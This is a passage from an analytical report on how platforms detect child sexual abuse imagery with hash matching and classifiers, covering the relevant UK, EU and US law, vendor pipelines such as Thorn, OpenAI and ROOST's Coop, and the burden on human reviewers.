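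The IWF's page *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* also promotes a narrower approach called upload prevention, which blocks abuse images before they spread through an encrypted service. The IWF presents it as compatible with privacy. If the software blocks a listed picture and tells no one, users lose much less privacy, because no reviewer sees the picture and the police get no report. A false match then only stops one photograph from being sent. However, a government could still widen the list to suppress a protest photograph, even without learning who tried to send it. Blocking also immediately shows an offender whether a picture is on the list, and it gives the police no lead to a child who needs help.

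### Nudity detection that reports to nobody

Phones can also run a nudity classifier and keep the result on the device. Apple announced such a feature for its Messages app in August 2021, at the same time as its CSAM plan, and many people confused the two. The classifier ran entirely on the device and didn't compare pictures with any list. The feature didn't send Apple the pictures, a record of the warnings, or any reports, and it didn't send reports to the police.

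Parents had to turn the feature on, and it worked only on children's accounts. If a child was about to view or send a sexually explicit picture, the phone displayed two warnings and asked each time whether to go ahead. Parents of children under 13 could choose to be notified if the child proceeded. The second warning mentioned this notification, which didn't include the picture.

A false positive from this classifier does little harm. A teenager who dismisses the warnings sees a harmless picture. A younger child's parent might get an unnecessary notification, but can look at the picture on the child's phone. A false positive rate that would be unacceptable in a system that reports people to the police may therefore be acceptable here.

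Nudity detection also avoids some of the problems that make CSAM classifiers unsuitable for phones. Developers can train a nudity model on lawful adult pornography, so nobody could recover abuse images from it, and the model doesn't need a secret list. But it can't distinguish abuse from other nudity, and adults may lawfully send each other nude pictures, so blocking makes sense mainly for children.

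The parental notification is the most doubtful part of the design. Abelson and colleagues point out that most threats to children come from people they know, including relatives, and that some children, such as gay teenagers, need privacy at home. A notification may help a child being pressured by a stranger, but it may endanger a child with a violent parent. Apple did consider a related case, in which a controlling partner forces an adult to use an account registered to a child under 13. The adult would see both warnings and could decline to continue, in which case the phone would send no notification.

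In June 2026 the IWF backed a British government move to require technology companies to detect and block nudity on children's devices. Apple's 2021 design let parents decide whether to turn the feature on and let the child continue past a warning, and compulsory blocking would remove both choices. A mistaken block could do more harm than a mistaken warning, for instance by stopping a 15-year-old from sending a doctor a photograph of a rash.

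A rule limited to children's devices also requires someone to identify which devices belong to children. If companies do this by checking ages, adults will have to hand over information too, even though the classifier itself reports nothing. Once every child's phone has the classifier, a software update could add reporting. Abelson and colleagues make the same point about other kinds of scanning, where only a policy decision or the lack of a software update may prevent expansion.

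### What a hash gives away about its image

StopNCII and Take It Down have users hash intimate pictures on their own devices, so nobody has to send the pictures to a stranger. This protects users only if the hashes are safe to share.

NCMEC told users of Take It Down that nobody could recreate an image from its hash. Hawkes and colleagues tested this claim on four hash functions, including PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and PDQ, which Take It Down uses. Using only the hashes and a public collection of celebrity portraits, they produced approximate versions of the original images. Many showed recognisable features, such as hair length, face shape and some of the background. The researchers concluded that platforms should treat perceptual hashes almost as carefully as the images themselves.

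The reconstructed pictures are evidence that hashes leak information, but the measurements are less alarming than the conclusion Hawkes and colleagues draw. They hashed each reconstruction and its original and counted the share of bits that agreed. Reconstructions from PDQ hashes agreed with the originals on an average of 54.8% of bits when PDQ was also the measure. Two unrelated pictures would agree on about 50% by chance, and two portraits might agree on more because faces have similar layouts, so Hawkes and colleagues overstate the leak when they interpret 50% agreement as recovering half of the image's features. PhotoDNA hashes, which are much longer, leaked more. Their reconstructions agreed with the originals on 87% of bits under the simplest of the three measures and 61% under PDQ.

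A PDQ hash holds as much information as 32 characters of text, so it can't contain a whole photograph. It records roughly where the light and dark areas are, and reconstruction software fills in the rest with details typical of the pictures it was trained on. The study didn't use intimate images or test whether an acquaintance could identify someone from a reconstruction, but it shows that NCMEC's assurance was too strong. The researchers wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023 and had received no reply when they published. StopNCII also uses PDQ for images, so the finding presumably applies to it.

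Madden and colleagues also studied reconstructing images from hashes. They propose randomly flipping bits to defend against evasion, which would also remove some of the information in a hash.

Hawkes and colleagues recommend private set intersection, the method in Apple's plan, for these services. A platform would then learn a victim's hash only if it already stored a matching picture. Existing methods were too slow for platforms that hold billions of images, and in 2024 the researchers knew of none designed for a service that is run by a third party such as NCMEC and receives only a few hashes from each user.

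Private set intersection normally finds only identical values. That suited NeuralHash, but PDQ would miss many altered copies if it required exact matches.

Until such a system exists, Hawkes and colleagues advise people to submit hashes only of pictures that are already online or that they have serious reason to expect will appear there soon. Someone threatened by a blackmailer meets that condition and has good reason to use the service. An attacker would first have to obtain the hash and could then recover only a rough approximation of the picture, while the blackmailer already has the original. The advice matters more for people who face no particular threat but are considering submitting hashes of all their private pictures as a precaution.

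## How the law treats a match and a score

Lawmakers have been more willing to require hash matching than classifiers. A regulator can tell a company to compare uploads with a list and then check whether it does. A regulator that wants companies to run a classifier also has to consider which model and threshold to use and how many mistakes to accept, and there is no independent benchmark for CSAM to settle those questions.

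### Britain's codes of practice

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to reduce the risk of illegal content, and Ofcom publishes codes of practice that recommend measures for doing so. A platform that follows them meets its duty, and one that takes another approach has to show that it does too, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK intimate image abuse rules sharpen expectations for platforms, search engines*.

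Ofcom issued its first illegal content codes on 24 February 2025. They recommend hash matching for known CSAM on services with more than 7 million monthly British users and at least a medium risk of carrying such images. The recommendation also covers high-risk services with more than 700,000 users and high-risk file-sharing services of any size. The only other automated detection in those codes compares links with a list of web addresses known to carry CSAM, and neither measure can find a new image.

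On 16 November 2026 the government laid before Parliament a second round of changes to Ofcom's online safety codes. The changes extend hash matching for known CSAM to pornography services and recommend hash matching for terrorist material, according to the online safety minister's written statement (Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*). They are not yet in force. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures start 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they can't start before mid-January 2027. Long recesses don't count towards the 40 days, so a later start is more likely.

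The government has overstated the legal status of the changes. *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a press release from DCMS, the department responsible for online safety, has a headline about new laws that "force" pornography sites to use the technology. It also advertises that a platform can remove a match "without anyone having to see it first". This is true, but it also means that a wrong list entry or a forged match can get an image removed without anyone checking it.

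For terrorist content, Ofcom's 2025 proposal covered large services at medium or high risk, and high-risk file-sharing services of any size, according to a summary by Open Rights Group (2025), which campaigns on digital rights.

The bigger change is a separate new code for "unknown content", listed among the drafts in DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). The code recommends that some services use "proactive technology" to find new CSAM. The Act's definition of that term includes both image matching and image classification, but in practice the recommendation points towards classifiers because the material is new. When Ofcom consulted on measures of this kind, SCL, a British society for technology law, published *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures: Principles-Based or Vague?* (2025).

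The same package recommends that platforms ban users who share CSAM. This makes a wrong flag more harmful, because the user can lose their account, as happened to the San Francisco father with his Google account. Ofcom also plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against more kinds of harm.

The codes don't cover private messages, because the Act bars Ofcom from recommending proactive technology for them. Ofcom told TechRadar that its proposals respected that limit (*Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026*). Ofcom can also issue a Technology Notice, which orders a particular provider to deal with terrorist or child abuse content. For child abuse, the order can cover private messages. Before Ofcom can use this power, the Secretary of State must approve minimum standards of accuracy, and technologies that meet them must be accredited, as Ofcom explains in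 its account of how it is implementing the Act. Accrediting a classifier for new CSAM would mean measuring its recall on real abuse images, which could produce the independent test that the field lacks.

### Intimate images and unverified hashes

Ofcom decided in May 2026 to recommend hash matching for intimate image abuse as well (*Detecting intimate image abuse*, 2026). It expected the measure to come into force in autumn 2026 and suggested StopNCII as a suitable source of hashes.

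Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which went to Parliament in June, sets out a measure for publicly shared images and videos. It covers services at high risk of intimate image abuse if they are mainly pornographic, have more than 700,000 monthly British users, or store and share files. It also covers large services at medium risk. Providers should use perceptual matching. They may use cryptographic hashes instead only for video, and only when their hash list doesn't support perceptual matching.

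Nobody checks StopNCII's pictures before listing them, and Open Rights Group objected that an unverified database creates a high risk of abuse. Ofcom's draft therefore distinguishes verified hashes, which someone had determined to be of intimate image abuse when they entered the database, from unverified ones. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the platform must review the upload. After that, it may remove matches automatically, depending on its confidence in its system. If it changes the match threshold, it must review the next match.

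This should stop the crudest abuse, such as someone submitting the hash of a rival's publicity photograph. It is less effective against someone who submits a lawful nude picture of another person, because a reviewer can't tell from the picture whether that person consented.

The rule can also let a platform remove a harmless image without review. If the first upload to match an unverified hash is an unrelated beach photograph, the reviewer rejects the match. The hash normally stays on the list, though, because a harmless near match is poor evidence that the original image was harmless. Under the draft, a perceptual match justifies deleting a hash only if the provider reasonably believes it is identical to the upload's hash. The next match is no longer the first, so the platform may remove it without review, even if it is another beach photograph from the same afternoon. Ofcom reduces this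 risk by requiring people to check an appropriate proportion of matches, but the platform chooses the proportion.

Ofcom sets no match threshold either. It asks providers to balance precision against recall, taking into account how common the abuse is on their service, what share of matches are false and how well they catch those errors. Providers must record how they struck the balance and review it at least every six months. If Ofcom published even a summary of these records, outsiders would learn a good deal about error rates that companies now keep private.

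### The lapsed exemption for messages in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything their users post, but EU law allows narrower orders. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court may order a platform to remove posts identical or equivalent to an illegal one, as long as the platform doesn't have to assess them independently. The case concerned an insulting text post, but a perceptual hash match fits that condition fairly well. A classifier assesses images that nobody has judged, so a general order to run one would be much harder to defend.

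The ePrivacy Directive gives private messages extra protection by making communications confidential. Since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps and webmail, which left companies that already scanned messages for abuse images without a clear legal basis for doing so. Regulation 2021/1232 gave them a temporary exemption that permitted voluntary scanning for known CSAM, new CSAM and attempts to groom children.

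Under the exemption, a provider could not report previously unidentified material to the police or a hotline until a person had confirmed it. The regulation had no such rule for known material, so a provider could report a hash match automatically.

EU lawmakers extended the exemption once, to 3 April 2026, and then let it lapse. The website that carries IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* (November 2026) still listed a policy page called "EU ePrivacy Derogation Lapse", so the exemption was probably still out of force at the start of December, though a website menu is weak evidence. Without the exemption, a company that scans its European users' messages risks breaking national confidentiality laws, whichever detector it uses. The lapse does not affect the scanning of public posts.

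### What the proposed EU regulation would require

The exemption was meant to last only until the EU agreed on a permanent law, which the Commission proposed in May 2022. The proposal would let a court or independent authority issue a "detection order" compelling a service to search for known material, new material or grooming, even in end-to-end encrypted messages. An order for new material, which would require a classifier, would usually come only after hash matching under an order for known material had produced a significant number of reports.

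The European Parliament's position, from November 2023, would allow orders for both known and new material, but only against individual users or groups whom there are reasonable grounds to suspect, and not on end-to-end encrypted services. Parliament is concerned with whose messages a company scans. Once a judge has limited the order to suspects, the choice of detector matters less, because a classifier that wrongly flags one image in 1,000 would send reviewers only about ten harmless pictures from a group that shares 10,000 images.

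In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped compulsory detection from its position. The new position would make the exemption for voluntary detection permanent, for both known and new material, and have the Commission reconsider after three years whether to require detection.

The Council's version would come closest to restoring the situation before April 2026. It would leave companies to decide whether a classifier is accurate enough for private messages, although the Commission's review found too little data to judge whether the scanning was proportionate. Negotiations resumed in September 2026, when the IWF launched a "Petition No One Would Sign" in Brussels to press for a strong law.

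### Reporting without searching in the United States

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires a company to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of it. The largest services face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report and up to $1 million for later ones. The section does not require companies to monitor their users or search for such material. Britain has required services to send child abuse content to the National Crime Agency since April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom tightens online safety enforcement across major platforms*.

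The US statute doesn't specify when a detector's output amounts to knowledge. A match with an entry that NCMEC's analysts have checked three times seems likely to count, at least if the threshold is strict, while a classifier score of 0.6 on an image nobody has opened seems unlikely to. Companies have a strong incentive to report when in doubt, since they face fines for reporting too little and are protected from most lawsuits over what they report.

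Congress has a constitutional reason to leave searching voluntary. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but private companies may search their own systems freely. If a law forced them to search, defendants could argue that the companies were acting as government agents and needed warrants, and courts might exclude the evidence. The same problem can arise when NCMEC searches, because a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) that NCMEC was a governmental entity or agent. In that case, AOL's software had matched one image attached to an email, and NCMEC's analyst had opened the email and all four attachments.

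### Who opened the file

Without a warrant, American police may repeat a private party's search but may not go beyond it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1984 to a package that courier staff had opened. When police open an image that a company flagged by hash match, whether they go beyond the company's search depends on what counts as that search.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four images in Wilson's emails with images that its employees had earlier judged to be abuse material. Google reported them automatically, and nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the files. An investigator then opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to obtain warrants for Wilson's email account and home. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that opening the files was an unlawful search and vacated the conviction.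 It reasoned that the investigator had learned exactly what the images showed, while Google's report gave only a general category. Google's employees had also seen only other copies of the images, not the files in Wilson's account. A California appeals court had upheld Wilson's separate state conviction on the same facts a year earlier.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, took a similar view in *United States v. Maher* (2024). Google had matched a file in Maher's account without anyone opening it, and a state police investigator then opened it without a warrant. The court held that the match didn't permit the warrantless search, but it upheld the conviction because the police had acted in good faith on a question the court had not yet settled.

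Two other appeals courts had decided the opposite. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), which involved PhotoDNA, and *United States v. Miller* (2020), judges reasoned that a hash match made the content of a file nearly certain, so an officer who opened it learned almost nothing new. That reasoning suits a cryptographic hash but is weaker for a perceptual hash, because the certainty of a perceptual match depends on the threshold the company sets. Microsoft hasn't disclosed the threshold for PhotoDNA.

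A classifier flag fits neither line of cases. No employee has viewed a copy of the image, and a score doesn't make its content nearly certain, so even the judges in *Reddick* and *Miller* would have little reason to let police open the file without a warrant. If a company reviewer has looked at that exact file, police can open it without a warrant. A company that reports classifier flags without review therefore spares its moderators from seeing the images but creates a legal obstacle for police.

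Police can usually get past this obstacle by asking a judge for a warrant, which requires probable cause. A hash match to a checked list should generally be enough. A classifier score alone is harder to use, because where abuse images are rare, an image scored 0.97 may have far less than a 97% chance of showing abuse. The judge would need to know how often such flags are right on that company's uploads, and few companies publish this. The delay matters more for classifier flags than for most matches, because a child in a new image may still be at risk.

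### Identical copies and AI labels

In the United States, a platform's duty to remove intimate images begins with a complaint. The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025 and is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, gave platforms one year to set up a removal process. A platform that receives a valid request has 48 hours to remove the image, whether real or faked, and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

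On a strict reading of "identical", the Act requires only cryptographic matching. A platform could also use perceptual matching to find altered copies, which would probably serve the person depicted much better. Neither the Act nor Ofcom's measure calls for a classifier. Ofcom's measure covers both material already on a service and new uploads, whereas the Act doesn't require platforms to block future uploads.

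The AI label proposed in the STOP CSAM Act could give a classifier's output a different kind of legal weight. The duty to label would apply to information that is "reasonably available", and a prosecutor could argue that a signal like the one in OpenAI's classifier makes the information available. A platform that omitted the label despite a high score would then risk a fine, while one that applied it might mislabel a photograph of real abuse as AI-generated. A company could avoid this choice by not running such a signal. The bill would work better if it let platforms report the score itself, with the name and version of the model that produced it.

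## How platforms combine the two

Most laws that require detection ask for hash matching, so companies that also run a classifier usually do so by choice. Companies that use both tend to check each upload for an exact copy of a known image, then for a near copy, and then score it with a classifier. A person reviews the flagged images, reports any abuse material and adds its hash to a list. Thorn recommends much the same sequence to AI developers, and OpenAI suggests layered detection for riskier services, such as those that offer livestreaming or image generation.

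### One upload, stage by stage

Suppose someone uploads an abuse photograph that no reviewer has seen. The platform's server first computes the file's cryptographic hash and looks it up in its lists. The lookup takes almost no time and a match would almost certainly be correct, but this photograph has no match. The same lookup can save work on harmless files. If 10,000 people post identical copies of a joke picture, the server can scan the first copy and reuse the result for the rest.

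The server then computes a perceptual hash and searches the lists for hashes within the match threshold, but again finds nothing. People chose the lists, the threshold and the response to a match beforehand. Some platforms block and report a match automatically, and others hold it for a reviewer.

The classifier gives the photograph a score of 0.97, above the platform's review cut-off of 0.9, so the software hides the photograph and queues it for review. A platform also needs a rule for when the classifier returns no score. OpenAI says its general moderation service can return an error instead of scores. Software that treated the error as a pass would publish unscreened images.

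A reviewer opens the photograph and decides whether it shows abuse, which of NCMEC's four codes fits, and whether the child may be in danger now. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to decide in advance who reviews reports, how staff escalate urgent cases, and who may act against an account. According to OpenAI's 2025 account of its child safety work, its staff investigate further when there is evidence of ongoing abuse and send NCMEC a supplementary report for priority handling.

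After reporting the photograph, the platform adds its hash to its own list. If someone later uploads a smaller copy, the perceptual check catches it, and no reviewer has to see the photograph again. According to the Tech Coalition, the databases that companies match against can include material that platforms found themselves. NCMEC can also list the photograph so that other companies can detect copies. An entry on a company's own list may depend on one moderator's judgement, which is enough to justify blocking an upload but a weak basis for automatically reporting it to the authorities.

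### Why matching comes first

Hashing an image takes much less computing than running a large neural network on it, but hashing first saves little computing overall. If 60 of a million uploads match a list, the classifier still has to score the other 999,940. Hashing first mainly spares people time and distress, because nobody needs to look at the 60 known images to find out what they show.

Matching also finds listed images more reliably. A classifier with 90% recall would catch about 54 of the 60 listed images and miss six. The 54 would join the review queue mixed in with family photographs, and reviewers would have to judge each from scratch. When an image matches, the platform can act at once and name the listed image in its report. A platform could get the same benefit by running both checks at the same time, provided that a match took precedence over a classifier score.

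### When the detectors disagree

A new abuse image usually gets a high classifier score but no hash match, and the platform treats the score as a guess that a person has to check. When an image has a match but a low score, the listed image may be a harmless-looking picture from a known series, or the classifier may have missed the abuse. The match may also be accidental, forged or the result of a mistaken entry in the list.

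A platform that removes matches automatically could use the classifier to choose which matches a person should review. Suppose it gets 1,000 matches in a day, two of them false. A classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would give low scores to about 100 of the correct matches and almost certainly to both false ones. If reviewers checked only the low-scoring matches, they would look at about 102 images instead of 1,000 and find both mistakes. This would not expose a forged match on adult pornography, which a classifier might well score highly. Reviewers would also need to know about series pictures, or they would reject correct matches that look harmless.

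### What companies have described

Google reported the hash matches in the Wilson case without anyone opening the files, but a person checked the San Francisco father's photographs after its classifier flagged them. The cases are years apart and Google may have changed its practice since, but it makes sense to treat the two kinds of detection differently. Google also supplies detectors to other companies, including the Content Safety API and YouTube's CSAI Match, which finds known abuse videos.

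In September 2025, OpenAI said it used Thorn's hash library and classifier alongside its own list of flagged images. Staff reviewed content only after a classifier flagged it. The company said it reported every instance of CSAM to NCMEC, including requests to generate it, and immediately banned the accounts involved.

Newsroom America did not name the "existing tool" that OpenAI's new classifier beat by flagging 48% fewer images. Thorn's Safer classifier is the most likely candidate, because OpenAI (2025) listed it in an October document on user safety among the tools it was using, along with blocklists from the IWF. If so, the 48% figure compares two suppliers' products. It would still be weak evidence about Thorn's current model, because Thorn keeps releasing new versions and OpenAI may have been running an older one. OpenAI still recommends Thorn's classifier to developers in its guide.

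Many OpenAI models run inside other companies' apps. If a user of one of these apps uploads or tries to generate abuse material, OpenAI notifies the developer and gives it a chance to ban that user. OpenAI bans developers who fail to fix a persistent problem. It also asks developers to attach a stable, anonymous identifier for each user to their requests, so that one person's abuse is easier to trace and doesn't lead to everyone else losing access. The new classifier needs a separate request, so a developer who wants to screen a picture before a chatbot describes it has to send the picture to the classifier first.

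Runway uses both hash matching and classifiers to scan whatever users provide, and other classifiers to look for attempts to create abuse material. According to McDowell, it permanently bans users who break its rule on sexual content involving children. Reviewing every flag by hand seems manageable with 516 reports in a year, although that total excludes flags that reviewers rejected.

Meta's main contribution to other platforms is its matching software. Besides PDQ, the company developed TMK+PDQF, which matches videos, according to the Tech Coalition. Its open-source Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA) uses such functions to compute a file's hash, compares it with "banks" of listed hashes and triggers the action the platform has chosen. A company can run HMA on its own servers and keep separate banks for CSAM, intimate images, terrorist content and other banned material. *CaseLinker* (Ramachandran,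 2026), a paper on software for child exploitation investigators, notes that HMA's modular design lets a company replace a hash function when a better one appears. The company would still need lists made with the new function.

### Searching for similar images

Discord, a chat service, has described a method that lies between matching and classification. The company adapted CLIP, an open OpenAI model that represents images and text as embeddings, to look for uploads that resemble known abuse images without being copies of them. The server compares the upload's embedding with stored embeddings and flags the upload if any of them is close enough.

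This search needs a collection of images that people have already judged, as hash matching does, but it can also find photographs nobody has listed, as a classifier can. For example, it can find another photograph from the same series as a confirmed one, which SSCD would treat as a different image. David Thiel searched LAION-5B in a similar way. A platform can add a newly confirmed image to the collection and start finding similar ones within minutes, without retraining.

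A close resemblance is much weaker evidence than a match. The nearest neighbours of an abuse image taken in a bathroom could include an innocent bath-time photograph, so a person has to check the results. Sharing the collection is also harder than sharing hashes, because embeddings from different networks aren't comparable. An embedding may also reveal more about its image than a short hash, since it contains many more numbers.

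According to its published roadmap, ROOST planned to add "semantic hash detection" to Coop, its free review tool, during 2026. The name suggests that the feature would combine hash matching with machine learning.

### Thorn's figures for each method

Thorn's product Safer offers both hash matching and classifiers. In 2025, 86 companies used Thorn's detection products, 43% more than a year earlier. These customers found 5.3 million suspected CSAM files, 1,458,545 through hash matching and 3,844,868 through the classifier, according to Thorn's *2025 Impact*. Companies rarely publish such a split. The two numbers add up exactly to the total, so Thorn counts no file under both methods.

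The classifier therefore found about 72% of the files. By contrast, Google estimates that about 90% of the imagery it reports is already known, and the Tech Coalition cites Facebook as saying that more than 90% of its reports to NCMEC in October and November 2020 concerned content it had already detected. These figures are not directly comparable with Thorn's, because Google and Facebook were counting reports, while Thorn counts suspected files, which include the classifier's mistakes.

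Suppose that 90% of the abuse images on Thorn's customers' services were already known and that hash matching found exactly those. Given the 1.46 million matches, there would be only about 160,000 new abuse images. Even if the classifier found all of them, only about 4% of its 3.8 million flags would be correct. The true precision could easily be much higher, because some customers may match hashes with other software and use Thorn only for new material, which would lower Thorn's count of matches. Customers that host image generators may also see an unusual amount of new material. Thorn could settle the question by publishing how many of the flags reviewers confirmed.

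### Coop, a free pipeline

A small company with a detector still needs a place for people to review flagged images, a record of their decisions and a way to send reports. ROOST built Coop to provide these, releasing a first version in February 2026 and version 1.0 later that year. Coop is free, and each company runs it on its own servers. It also handles appeals, so users can contest a reviewer's mistake.

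For known material, Coop uses HMA, which computes a PDQ hash for each image and an MD5 hash for each video, according to ROOST's *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)*, a page of Coop's documentation. ROOST says known content will match reliably even after slight modification. That is fair for PDQ on ordinary edits, but MD5 finds only exact copies, so Coop's protection against known videos is much weaker. For new material, Coop connects to Google's and OpenAI's classifiers, and only Google's covers video.

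Coop sends suspected CSAM to a separate queue that only administrators, moderation managers and child safety moderators can open. It then guides the reviewer through the report to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *Child Safety (NCMEC)*. Afterwards it can signal the platform's systems to preserve the user's data, but it doesn't store the data itself. A small company that overlooked preservation could send a good report and then no longer have the data when the police asked for more.

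The last stage, adding a confirmed image to a list, is still incomplete. The ROOST project roadmap includes letting a company add reviewed images to hash banks it has approved and record the false positives from each source. Those records could be as valuable as the ability to add images, because a company that sees that one list produces most of its false matches can tell the list-keeper or tighten the threshold for that list. ROOST also plans second reviews and test sets with known answers to check moderators' decisions.

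ROOST's published examples include Kyodo, a service with a small team that uses Coop. A service that uses Coop doesn't necessarily run either kind of detector, because the company has to get access to the hash lists and classifiers separately.

The table compares the arrangements. "Not named" marks details that the company left out of the account cited.

| Arrangement | Known material | New material | Human review | Source and date |
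|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hash matching, including images its own staff have judged | Its own classifier | None for the matches in *Wilson*; a person checked the San Francisco father's pictures | Court ruling, 2021; New York Times, 2022 |
| OpenAI | Its own flagged images and Thorn's library | Thorn's classifier | Experts, after a classifier flag | OpenAI, September 2025 |
| Runway | Databases, not named | CSAM classifier, not named | Everything flagged | McDowell, May 2026 |
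| Meta's HMA | PDQ and other hashes, with banks the platform chooses | Outside its scope | The platform decides | ROOST, undated |
| Thorn's Safer | Hash matching | Thorn's classifier | The customer decides | Thorn, figures for 2025 |
| Coop | HMA | Google's and OpenAI's classifiers | Restricted queue | ROOST, November 2026 |

None of these accounts gives a match threshold, a classifier cut-off or the share of flags that reviewers rejected. McDowell doesn't say how many of Runway's 516 reports came from matching and how many from classification. An outsider can therefore describe the order of checks at several companies but can't calculate how well any combination works.

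### Who has to look

Adding a classifier to a hash matcher creates most of the review work. If each of the 3.8 million classifier flags at Thorn's customers in 2025 had taken 30 seconds to review, the total would have been about 32,000 hours, or roughly 18 people working full-time for a year. Split equally among 86 companies, that is about an hour a day each. The actual split is surely very unequal, and a large platform could easily have a whole team reviewing flags full-time.

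Reviewing these images harms people. Bourke and Craun surveyed more than 600 staff of the US task forces that investigate internet crimes against children, and about a quarter reported high to severe symptoms of secondary traumatic stress, according to Ramachandran. The symptoms included intrusive thoughts, emotional numbness and constant alertness to danger. The rate for platform moderators could differ, because investigators have to study images closely for evidence, while moderators may see more images in a day and usually never learn whether anyone found the child.

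A more precise classifier reduces reviewers' exposure to abuse images less than its figures suggest. OpenAI's new model would spare reviewers many harmless pictures, but they would still see about as many abuse images as before. They might finish in half the time, which would be a real gain if the company didn't then give them more images to review.

Adding each confirmed image to the hash list straight away reduces reviewers' exposure, since more than half of the images that platforms sent NCMEC in 2025 were repeats. Blurring an image until the reviewer needs detail, or showing it in grey, can also help without changing the detector. OpenAI's guide also recommends a well-being programme for reviewers, which small companies will find harder to provide.

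Classifiers also help investigators search seized devices. Thorn says that 1,046 agencies use its tools for finding child victims and that 89% of investigators reported saving time with its classifier. It doesn't say how many investigators answered, and customers who disliked the tool may not have replied. The time savings are still plausible, because sorting 100,000 files so that the likely abuse images come first helps even if many scores are wrong.

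### Reports that police can use

Law enforcement and non-profit organisations say it is increasingly hard to keep up with the volume of reports, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. Automation is part of the cause, because a program can send a report in a second, while an officer may need an hour to find out that it is of no use. The German police's dropped reports and NCMEC's complaint about Amazon are examples of this problem.

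Reporting a correctly identified image is of little use if the report doesn't help police find the person who uploaded it. OpenAI's guide advises companies to include IP addresses, device identifiers and anything else that could identify the suspect or the right jurisdiction. Companies can collect these automatically, so there is little excuse for leaving them out. The report should also state whether a hash match or a classifier score triggered it and whether a person opened the file, since in the United States these details can determine whether police need a warrant. ROOST's roadmap includes continuous checks that Coop's reports to NCMEC are complete, and follow-up reports linked to the original.

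Free tools will probably increase the number of reports. According to ROOST, a small group of companies sends the overwhelming majority of reports to hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. If 1,000 of those providers each sent one report a day, NCMEC would receive 365,000 more a year, an increase of under 2% on its 2025 total. That increase is tolerable if the reports are good. A large company loosening its threshold is a more serious danger, as Amazon's million reports showed.

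OpenAI is also offering investigators software to handle the material they receive. According to Newsroom America, the first tool will help them read long chat logs and the data that companies hand over under legal orders, draw up timelines and spot possible connections, with each finding linked to its source. Officers need those links to check a summary before relying on it.

### Vetting and small services

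A company that wants to screen uploads for CSAM needs a hash function, a hash list, a classifier and a way to report, and may have to apply for each separately. It can download PDQ freely. Eligible companies can sublicense PhotoDNA through Pathways, a free Tech Coalition programme aimed mainly at smaller firms. Matching against NCMEC's list through HMA requires credentials from NCMEC, and using OpenAI's classifier requires OpenAI's approval. ROOST has complained that long approval processes and unaffordable tools leave platforms rebuilding basic functions instead of working on the harms particular to their communities.

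The vetting is reasonable because an offender with free access to a classifier could use it to test altered images in private, and a company that can't review flags might report innocent people or ignore real abuse. But many small firms lacked the money to build the review process and the link to NCMEC that approval requires. According to ROOST, Coop is the only free tool that provides both. It removes the cost of building them for companies that have someone who can install and run it.

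Someone still has to review the flagged images. On a service with 100,000 uploads a day, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000 would give its reviewer about 100 false flags a day, or 50 minutes of work, and occasionally an image of child sexual abuse. At a company of four people, that reviewer may be the founder, working alone with no counsellor to call. A strict cut-off that produces a few flags a week may be the only one such a company can responsibly use, even though it will miss more harmful images.

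Help with installation is also scarce. ROOST runs regular sessions where companies adopting HMA solve problems live and meet other adopters. It took these over from the Tech Coalition in June 2025. The IWF's Image Intercept needs less expertise, but only eligible small businesses can use it.

### A few suppliers

Many platforms depend on the same few organisations, so an error at one of them can affect dozens of platforms. Thorn supplies both a library of hashes and a classifier. Hive also offers Thorn's classifier, so a company that buys from both doesn't get a second, independent one. NCMEC supplies the main American hash list, helped OpenAI build its classifier and receives platforms' reports.

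Platforms that share a classifier also miss the same images. Suppose an offender posts a new image to two platforms whose classifiers each have 90% recall. If the two models fail independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one platform flags the image. If both platforms run the same model at the same cut-off, the chance is 90%. This affects other platforms too, because one correct flag is enough for reviewers to list the image and for all other platforms to start matching it.

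OpenAI's release gives platforms another supplier, which should help, but because it is free, it may also hurt the other suppliers. Thorn funds its platform safety work entirely from the revenue that work brings in, so a free rival could take customers from it and leave platforms with no more choice than before. Companies that use OpenAI's classifier also send their users' pictures to OpenAI's servers, whereas PDQ and HMA run on a company's own machines. If OpenAI withdrew the service or changed its terms, a small platform that had dropped its previous classifier could suddenly lose its only automated check for new material. If it ran its own hash matching, it could still detect known images.

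Companies also share information about accounts. Through the Tech Coalition's Lantern programme, which OpenAI has begun to take part in, they exchange signals about child sexual exploitation, such as the hash of an image or a username connected with abuse. Sharing signals can help identify people whom neither detector would catch, such as someone who grooms a child in a game and then moves the conversation to another app before any image exists. It can also spread mistakes. If Google had shared the San Francisco father's details, he might have lost accounts at companies that had never seen his photographs. A company that receives a signal should treat it as a reason to look at its own evidence, and a company that sends one should correct it after learning that the person was innocent.
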